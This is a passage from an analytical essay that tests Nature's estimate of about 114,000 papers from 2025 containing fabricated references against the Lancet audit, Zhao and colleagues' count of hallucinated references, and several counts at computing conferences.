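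| All Crossref records, 2024 | 10.12 million | 164,000 | 129,000 to 209,000 |

The choice of count changes the total almost fourfold, while the top of each interval is about 1.6 times the bottom.

Seven million is plausible for a broad count. In Saqr's data, the number of records doubles every 9.8 years, or grows about 7% a year. At that rate, the 6.0 million articles in Dimensions would have grown to 6.4 million in 2025, and conference papers and book chapters could easily account for the rest. This is only a reconstruction, and Nature's team may have reached its figure another way.

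A larger count of publications does not necessarily give a better estimate. In *2025 Update*, an analysis of the journal market, Crotty (2025) points out that databases built on DOIs label many magazine pieces as articles, including some from *Scientific American*, and that users can't easily filter them out. Such pieces often have no reference list and so cannot contain a fabricated reference. If they and similar items made up a tenth of the seven million, and the sample contained none of them, the estimate would fall from 114,000 to about 102,000.

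### Extending the rate to other publishers

The total also depends on how much of the literature comes from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Two methods give rough estimates of their combined output in 2025.

One starts with Elsevier, which published over 795,000 articles that year, according to RELX's *Corporate Responsibility*, a report by its parent company. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) gives the number of journal and conference papers in Dimensions from each publisher since 1997. Elsevier has 15.7 million, Springer Nature 8.0 million, Wiley 6.1 million, Taylor & Francis 3.5 million and Sage 2.2 million. Elsevier's share of the group is therefore 44%. If it had the same share in 2025, the five published about 1.8 million papers. An average over almost thirty years is a rough guide to a single year, and the true figure could well be higher. (The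 same counts show why a sample split equally among the publishers would need weights, since Elsevier is seven times the size of Sage.)

The other estimate uses market shares. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière, 2024) found that the five largest publishers produced 37% of the journal articles in Dimensions in 2021. That share of 6.0 million articles is 2.2 million. The study's five included MDPI, a large open-access publisher, while Nature's five included the smaller Sage instead, so the total for Nature's five would be somewhat lower.

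Between 1.8 and 2.2 million papers would make up about 26% to 31% of the seven million. At a rate of 1.625%, 29,000 to 36,000 of them would be affected. The remaining 70% or so of the 114,000 affected papers would come from publishers whose papers the team didn't examine.

The five publishers' share looks much larger in a selective database. Van Bellen and colleagues put the five largest publishers at 59% of Web of Science articles in 2021. Crotty put them at 61% in 2024, or 57% with newer and more specialised journals included. Web of Science chooses journals partly by how often other papers cite them and leaves out most small independent ones. Using its count therefore reduces reliance on unexamined publishers, but the resulting total of 42,000 covers a much narrower literature.

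The next table again uses a total of seven million papers and assumes that the five publishers produced 30% of them, or 2.1 million. Every row includes those publishers' roughly 34,000 affected papers.

| Rate at all other publishers | Affected papers elsewhere | Total | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 59,000 | 0.8% |
| 1.625% | 80,000 | 114,000 | 1.6% |
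| 3% | 147,000 | 181,000 | 2.6% |

Evidence about the other publishers is mixed. They publish much of the research from countries with strong local journals. For example, van Bellen and colleagues found that the five largest publishers published only 14% of Indonesia's papers in the natural and medical sciences, and 5% in the social sciences. Many of the small journals that selective databases omit cover the social sciences and humanities.

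The subjects these journals cover are a poor guide to whether they have more or fewer fabricated references. Gray found that words typical of AI writing increased least in philosophy, history and law, where they were about 1.3 times as frequent in 2024 as they had been earlier, compared with 3.7 times in engineering. That suggests a lower rate of fabricated references in humanities journals. But Zhao and colleagues found markedly more hallucinated references in the social sciences than in most other fields, although that result comes from preprints and working papers.

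Journal prestige also doesn't show whether the rate elsewhere is higher or lower. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by how often they published highly cited papers. The bottom group had markedly more hallucinated references and the top group markedly fewer, but the eight groups between them showed no consistent trend. If the same is true outside biomedicine, the small journals with the most hallucinated references may raise the overall rate, while most of the others have rates similar to those of the large publishers' ordinary titles. The rate elsewhere is unlikely to be exactly 1.625%, but this evidence doesn't make a lower rate clearly more likely than a higher one.

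### Correcting for missed papers

The estimate so far also assumes that the software flagged every affected paper in the sample. If it did not, the remedy is to divide the number of confirmed papers by the software's sensitivity, which is the share of affected papers that it catches:

Estimated affected papers = confirmed papers ÷ sensitivity

With a sensitivity of 70%, the 65 confirmed papers imply about 93 affected ones, or 2.3% of the sample.

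| Share of affected papers caught | Affected papers in the sample | Rate | Total in 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65 | 1.6% | 114,000 |
| 90% | 72 | 1.8% | 126,000 |
| 70% | 93 | 2.3% | 163,000 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.3% | 228,000 |

Veracity's sensitivity is unknown, and other tools' sensitivities vary too much to provide an estimate. Of the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, one caught 97% of the problematic references and another caught 55%. The sample would contain about 67 affected papers if Veracity performed like the first tool, and about 119 if it performed like the second.

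These rates are for single references, and the software has several chances to flag a paper with several fabrications. If each chance is independent, a tool that catches 70% of fabricated references would flag 91% of papers with two of them and 97% of papers with three. The gain is modest in practice because most affected papers have only one or two fabrications. The chances also aren't really independent, because if the software can't read a paper's reference list, it misses every fabrication in it.

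The estimate of sensitivity also has a margin of error. If a researcher planted 100 fabricated references and the software caught 70, its true sensitivity could be between about 60% and 78%. The corrected number of affected papers would be between 83 and 108, before allowing for chance in the sample.

Wrong confirmations would lower the estimate. If five of the 65 papers cited real works that the checkers had failed to find, only 60 would remain, and correcting for a sensitivity of 70% would raise that to about 86. The net correction is probably upwards unless the checkers made many such mistakes, because a person looked for false alarms but, as far as is publicly known, nobody looked for misses.

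### Testing the papers that software passed

The team could have estimated how many fabricated references the software missed by checking every reference in a random sample of unflagged papers by hand. Finding none would not prove that the software had missed none, but it would put an upper limit on how many it was likely to have missed.

If nobody finds an affected paper among 400, the true rate among unflagged papers could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 400 is 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of papers checked. If nobody found an affected paper among 100, the limit would be about 3%.

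For example, if 3,000 of the 4,000 papers had no flags, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 22 missed papers, for a total of at most about 87 affected papers, or 2.2% of the sample. If the software had caught only 70% of the affected papers, it would have missed about 28, and a check of 400 unflagged papers would find none of them only about 2% of the time. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the software had caught more than 70%.

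If the check found even one missed paper, the best estimate would be seven or eight misses among the 3,000, since each checked paper represents 7.5 of them. The 95% interval for one case in 400 extends to 1.4%, which would allow as many as 42 misses.

The drawback is that checking 400 papers by hand would take more than 1,300 hours, assuming 40 references per paper (16,000 in total) and five minutes per reference. A researcher could cut this time drastically by using simple searches to clear the references that match a real record in every detail, and checking only the rest by hand.

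A second checking tool offers an estimate that takes less work, through capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose that people check everything a different tool flags in the same sample and confirm 60 papers, 50 of which are among the original 65. The second tool has found 50 of the 65 papers known to be affected, or 77%. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 60 papers are 77% of the total, so the total is about 78. That estimate would be too low if both tools tend to miss the same papers, which may happen when a fabrication closely resembles a real work.

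### Counting papers and counting references

The 114,000 figure is for papers, and the number of fabricated references in them must be larger. Topaz told Retraction Watch about one paper in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

The outside accounts do not give the number of fabricated references in the 65 papers, so any conversion from papers to references has to use an average from another study. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, as CIDRAP reports, or 1.44 per affected paper. (Retraction Watch gives the first number as 4,406, apparently because someone swapped two digits.) At that average, 114,000 papers would contain about 164,000 fabricated references. The higher average in *Testing Our Foundations*, 2.1 per affected paper, would give about 244,000.

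The low averages fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of the increase in papers with untraceable references came from papers with only a few of them. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 1.43 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.018 points.

The problem looks much more common as a share of papers than as a share of references. At 40 references per paper, seven million papers have 280 million references. If 164,000 of those are fabricated, that is about one reference in 1,700, whereas one paper in 62 contains at least one fabricated reference.

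Zhao and colleagues estimate that 2025 papers in four archives contain 146,932 hallucinated references. Readers can easily confuse this figure with Nature's 114,000 because the two are similar in size, but it is a number of references, not papers, and covers only part of the literature.

### Four versions of the total

Nature's estimate has been reported with different figures. Retraction Watch quotes Nature as saying that AI-generated "invalid references" might appear in tens of thousands of 2025 publications. The Slop also uses "tens of thousands", but later in the same article gives the extrapolated figure as more than 110,000. In a post dated April 3, 2026, Morley wrote that "we're estimating hundreds of thousands of papers affected in 2025". The lowest reported figure, at least 10,000, is the minimum that "tens of thousands" could mean.

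The table converts each figure into the number of affected papers expected in a sample of 4,000, if the year's total was seven million.

| Figure | Source | Equivalent in 4,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | Lowest reading of "tens of thousands" | 6 or more |
| Tens of thousands | Nature, as quoted by Retraction Watch | 6 to 57 |
| More than 110,000 | The Slop | 63 or more |
| Hundreds of thousands | Morley | 114 or more |

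Ten thousand is a very cautious minimum. It is 0.14% of seven million, and the team confirmed about eleven times as many affected papers as that rate would predict for its sample. Even if half of the 65 confirmations were wrong and no other publisher had any affected papers, there would still be about 17,000 among the five publishers' 2.1 million papers.

The sample best supports the phrase "tens of thousands" because that estimate doesn't depend on the publishers the team left out. The five publishers alone probably account for around 30,000 affected papers. It is unclear whether Nature chose the phrase for this reason or simply to be careful with a rough estimate.

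The figure of 110,000 is a reasonable central estimate if we accept the seven million and assume that other publishers resemble the five. But "more than" wrongly implies that it is a minimum. Chance alone could put the total at 89,000, and a rate of 0.5% at the other publishers would bring it down to 59,000. The Slop expects a higher figure because smaller publishers have fewer resources for screening. Missed papers are a better reason to expect one, since they would raise the total in any case.

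Morley's post gives no calculation. Taken literally, "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, or 2.9% of seven million. The total could reach that level if the software caught only 57% of affected papers, or if the rate at other publishers was 3.4%, about twice the rate in the sample. Smaller errors could also combine to nearly reach it. If the software caught 70% of affected papers and the true rate at other publishers was 3%, the total would be about 196,000.

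The difference may also come from what Morley was counting. The post refers to papers with "hallucinated citation issues", which could include real works that an AI cited with the wrong details. In the trade article, Morley describes the line from real to fake as "a blurry continuum". Counting every paper that has a reference with a wrong DOI, journal or list of authors could plausibly double the total. Or Morley may have been speaking loosely about a number slightly above 100,000.

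## How the result compares with other counts

Several other teams have counted fabricated references in papers from 2025. Their results range from one affected paper in 458, in biomedicine, to at least one in 20 in parts of computer science. Nature's figure of about one in 62 lies between them. The teams studied different fields and counted in different ways, and some of the methods produce very different results for the same papers.

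### The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers

Topaz and colleagues started with 125.6 million references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers. They kept the 97.1 million (77%) that carried a PubMed ID and set aside the rest, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. Their software then compared each reference with the PubMed record for its ID and flagged those that did not match.

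Most disagreements have innocent causes, and Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team first removed flags caused by garbled text. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then screened out references that looked like careless versions of real ones. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", apparently a shortened title for a real study of people with intellectual disabilities. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as an error if the work existed but its identifier belonged to something else.

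This process found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025.

Three reviewers independently judged 500 entries, rather than all 4,046, in a masked test, which normally means that they could not see the software's verdict. The software's precision in the test was 91%, so roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 should be real fabrications. The reviewers' kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.71, so they must have agreed more often than the letter's figure of about seven in every ten cases.

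The test did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the audit's limitations, along with the exclusion of references without PubMed IDs and of papers outside the open-access archive. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". For example, each filter removes false alarms but may also remove some fabrications, and the letter gives no figures for either.

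### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without judging individual references, by measuring how far the share of untraceable titles had risen since chatbots appeared:

Hallucination rate = untraceable share now − untraceable share before chatbots

If 1,000 of every 100,000 references were untraceable in 2021 and 1,270 are untraceable now, the excess is 270, or 0.27% of all references. The calculation doesn't show which 270 of the 1,270 are hallucinated. Each untraceable reference has a 21% chance of being hallucinated (270 ÷ 1,270), so accusing an author because a reference is untraceable would be wrong about four times in five. When the researchers studied which authors cite hallucinated works, they gave each untraceable reference a probability of this kind instead of classifying it as hallucinated or not.

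The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month in their data.

| Collection | References checked | Hallucinated share | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
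| PubMed Central (biomedicine) | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Badalova and Mayr present these percentages as rates for 2025, but the rate was rising, so the average for the year was probably lower. The researchers assumed that the trend would continue to December and estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for the year.

The method depends on the rate of ordinary failures staying the same. If the software searched for the 2025 references before the databases had added the newest works, some of the excess would come from that delay. PubMed Central supplies nearly two-thirds of the August total. If ordinary failures there had risen by only 0.1 percentage points, the hallucinated share would fall from 0.27% to 0.17%, and the monthly count from 8,140 to about 5,100. The same change would barely affect the SSRN figures.

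However, there is good evidence that language models caused much of the rise. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing tend to have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers. A delay in the databases would not obviously produce either result.

### Computing conferences

Computer scientists have checked their own conferences more closely than most fields have. Several teams also applied the same method to earlier years, which shows how many papers it would count even without AI.

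Sakai and colleagues found fabricated references in 20 of the 7,236 papers presented at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 (0.28%), and in 275 of 10,606 in 2025 (2.59%). The rate also rose during 2025, from 1.8% at NAACL, the first of the three, to 1.9% at ACL and 3.7% at EMNLP. People checked every flagged paper in both years. If they had often mistaken real references for fabricated ones, they should have found many more than 20 cases in 2024.

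The true rate is probably higher. To keep the work manageable, the researchers considered only references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in their own field.

Bienz and colleagues checked the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from before and after chatbots became available. They found no affected papers in 2021, but 13 of 353 (3.7%) in 2025, with rates at individual conferences ranging from under 2% to nearly 6%. With only 13 cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.2% to 6.2%. Their software flagged every reference that did not exactly match a record, typically leaving five to ten per paper for a person to check. This is a lot of work, but it makes a slightly altered title less likely to be missed.

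Xu and colleagues studied a much larger collection, 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Of the papers from 2025, 1.61% had an invalid reference, almost exactly Nature's rate. But the average for 2020 to 2024 was already 0.89%, and the rate hardly changed in the first two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Among those older cases, sixteen papers cited AugMix, a well-known machine learning paper, under the same wrong title, which apparently came from the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. Copied mistakes like this cannot explain all of the earlier rate, because the researchers could not trace most of the invalid references.

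If Nature's checks resembled those of Xu and colleagues, a sample of the same size from before 2025 might have turned up about 36 such papers, compared with the 65 Nature found. If they resembled those of Sakai and colleagues, it might have turned up about seven. None of the outside accounts mentions Nature's team checking older papers, so there is no way to tell how many of the 65 reflect a problem that existed before 2025.

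The highest figures for conferences come from a more automated count by Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026). In *Phantom References*, they estimate that about one in twenty 2025 papers from NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references. They counted nonexistent works and real works with largely wrong author lists, but ignored errors in the year or venue.

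GPTZero's much-publicised check of NeurIPS papers from the same year found at least one such reference in only about 1.1% of them. For a fair comparison, the higher figure should also include papers with a single bad reference, and the two results then differ more than fivefold. Both checks covered the same conference and year, so the difference must come from the methods.

It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth. Russinovich and colleagues used their own tool, RefChecker, and had it search the web again for references it could not resolve. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, RefChecker caught almost all the faulty references but also flagged about half of the sound ones. That test covered only three documents and counted smaller errors as problems, so it can't be used to correct the NeurIPS figure. But it suggests that some of the references counted as likely hallucinations are genuine.

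In two later counts, people checked the doubtful references themselves. In September 2026, *Testing Our Foundations* reported that hallucinated references at SIGCSE, the main computing education conference, had risen from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. In November, the corrected version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 0.14% of references in surveys of language models were hallucinated. These were in four of the 50 surveys (8%). That share is higher than the share of references partly because the surveys averaged 186 references each, and a paper with more references is more likely to contain a bad one even if its authors are no more careless than others.

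Future counts may be harder to compare with these. ACL removed its 100 or more affected papers from the 2026 programme before publication, so its published proceedings should contain fewer fabricated references than those of 2025. That drop would result from the new checks and would not show that authors had become more careful.

### The counts side by side

The table gives each team's rate for 2025, except where it states another period. Rates per paper and per reference are not comparable.

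| Study | Unit counted | Field | What counts | Checking by people | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and Grounded AI | Papers | Five large publishers, mix of fields unknown | An "invalid" reference, exact rule unknown | Flagged papers, as far as is known | 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Papers | Biomedicine | Title matches no publication, among references with a PubMed ID | A test of 500 entries | 0.22% |
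| Zhao and colleagues | References | Four archives | Untraceable titles above the earlier level | Some untraceable references, to improve the software | 0.21% to 1.91% (August) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers | Computational linguistics | No such work, or at least two main details wrong | Every flagged paper | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Papers | High-performance computing | Title absent from the place cited | Every flagged reference | 3.7% |
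| Xu and colleagues | Papers | AI and computer security | Untraceable work or wrong title | Every flagged reference | 1.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers with at least two such references | AI and computer security | No such work, or largely wrong authors | Software searched the web again | About 5% |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | References | Surveys of language models | No work with that title and those authors | Every doubtful reference | 0.14% (September 2025 to January 2026) |

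Nature's rate is lower than those of most of the computing conferences, as expected if computer scientists use AI more than other researchers. The *Lancet* audit is the outlier among these counts.

### Nine affected papers or 65

At the *Lancet* rate of one in 458, a sample of 4,000 papers would contain about nine affected papers. Nature's team confirmed 65, or 7.4 times as many. Applied to seven million publications, the *Lancet* rate gives about 15,000 affected papers instead of 114,000.

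Chance cannot explain the gap, because even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with Nature's sample, 1.28%, is nearly six times the *Lancet* rate. Mistakes by Nature's checkers could explain it only if they were wrong about 56 of the 65 papers.

The dates of the papers might explain a little of the difference. If Nature's team had taken all its papers from the end of 2025, the right comparison would be closer to the audit's rate for early 2026, one in 277. At that rate, about 14 papers would be affected. Even a sample of only review articles, which had 57% more fabricated references than other papers in the audit, would have far fewer than 65 affected papers.

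The choice of publishers is more likely to widen the gap than to close it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references appeared disproportionately in large open-access journals and publishers. According to the team's audit website, one unnamed publisher had a rate more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. Nature's sample left out some of the biggest open-access publishers, including MDPI and Frontiers. However, a reader pointed out below the article that Topaz's team had examined only open-access papers, so the team cannot tell from its data whether journals behind paywalls do better.

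### Differences between fields

Biomedicine may have fewer fabricated references than other fields. If 40% of Nature's sample was biomedical and had the *Lancet* rate, the other 60% would need a rate of about 2.6% to bring the whole sample to 1.6%. Some computing conferences reach that level, but chemistry, engineering, economics and history would also have to reach it on average.

Zhao and colleagues provide a better test, because they used broadly the same method in every field. Compared with PubMed Central, the share of hallucinated references was 1.4 times as high in arXiv and seven times as high in SSRN. If a sample were 40% biomedicine, 40% physical sciences and computing, and 20% social sciences, the average would be 0.65%, or 2.4 times the rate in PubMed Central alone.

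Differences between fields could plausibly account for a factor of about two in the 7.4-fold difference. Even that may be an overestimate, because nearly all of it comes from SSRN, whose working papers have mostly not been peer reviewed.

### Differences in definition

Topaz and colleagues counted only references whose titles matched no publication. Nature's team may also have counted references with real titles but the wrong authors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, including these raised the number of hallucinated references from 13 to 30. The number of papers containing hallucinated references would probably rise by a smaller proportion.

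Multiplying the two factors, 2.4 for field and 2.3 for definition, gives 5.5. This estimate is generous because both factors are near the top of what the evidence supports, but it still leaves part of the gap unexplained.

### References without a PubMed ID

The rest probably comes from the references that the *Lancet* audit set aside. PubMed assigns an ID to each article it lists, so an invented reference has no ID of its own and could enter the audit only if it carried another article's ID.

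Inera's *PubMed Reference Checking & Correction* describes how one widely used editing program searches PubMed for each reference in a manuscript. If the program finds the article, it adds a link to the PubMed record. If not, it inserts a comment so that an editor can ask the author about the reference. Because software like this makes invented articles less likely than genuine ones to get IDs, the audit searched for fabrications mainly among references that had already passed a check.

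For some of the 4,046 fabricated references that had an ID, an author's chatbot may have supplied a false one along with the rest of the reference. Another reader of Retraction Watch suggests that matching software at publishers or at PubMed Central sometimes attaches the ID of a vaguely similar article. Both probably happen, but nobody has published a breakdown.

The same reader gives an example of what the audit could not detect, a 2025 materials science paper with nine apparently invented references. Several list placeholder authors such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and none of their DOIs work. The reader says that a search for reference entries with both names led to more than 300 other suspicious articles. This is only an online comment, but it lists the nine DOIs, so anyone can test them. The audit would also have missed the paper because PubMed doesn't cover its journal.

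According to the letter, the team kept only references with a PubMed ID. Badalova and Mayr instead describe the 97.1 million references as those with a DOI or a PubMed ID. If that were right, the audit could have caught many references with made-up DOIs.

The 28.5 million excluded references could easily contain most of the fabrications. If only one in 1,000 was fabricated, that would add 28,500 fabricated references to the 4,046 that the audit found, making the total about eight times as large. The number of affected papers would probably grow by somewhat less, because some papers would have several fabricated references.

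### One archive counted twice

Two teams examined papers from PubMed Central, so comparing their results directly tests how much the method matters. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there had about 51 references each. At their rate of 0.27%, that means about 1,390 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025. This is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of the year, when the problem should have been slightly worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute twice as many hallucinated references to August alone as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years.

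Either the audit missed most of the fabricated references, or Zhao and colleagues mistook ordinary failures for hallucinations, or both. Differences in field or definition cannot explain the gap, because both counts cover biomedicine and both teams looked for titles that match no real work. If the true excess were 0.17% instead of 0.27%, as in the earlier example, the gap would still be 17-fold. It would disappear only if almost all of the rise in untraceable references since 2022 were unrelated to fabrication, which is hard to reconcile with the link to AI writing.

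Journal editors are also unlikely to have already removed most of the fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

This comparison suggests that the *Lancet* figure is much too low for biomedicine, but it does not show that Nature's figure is right. If Nature's 65 papers had between 1.4 and two fabricated references each, the sample would have roughly 230 to 325 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The estimate for PubMed Central is four to six times that rate.

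Counting papers instead of references brings the results closer together. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one untraceable reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The rise in PubMed Central was probably near the bottom of that range, which is not far from Nature's 1.6%. But this measure is probably too low, because many papers already had an untraceable but genuine reference, and adding a hallucinated reference to such a paper does not change the share.

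### What could settle the difference

Nature's team could distinguish between the remaining explanations with data it presumably already has. If 1,600 of its 4,000 papers were biomedical, three or four of those would be affected at the *Lancet* rate, compared with 26 at Nature's overall rate. A count close to four would mean that biomedicine has far fewer fabricated references than other fields, while a count close to 26 would suggest that the method explains the difference.

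The team could then look up those biomedical papers in PubMed Central and count how many of their fabricated references carry a PubMed ID. If only about one in seven does, the audit's restriction to references with IDs would be enough to explain the gap. If most do, the audit's software must have examined similar references without flagging them, and the filters would be the first thing to check.
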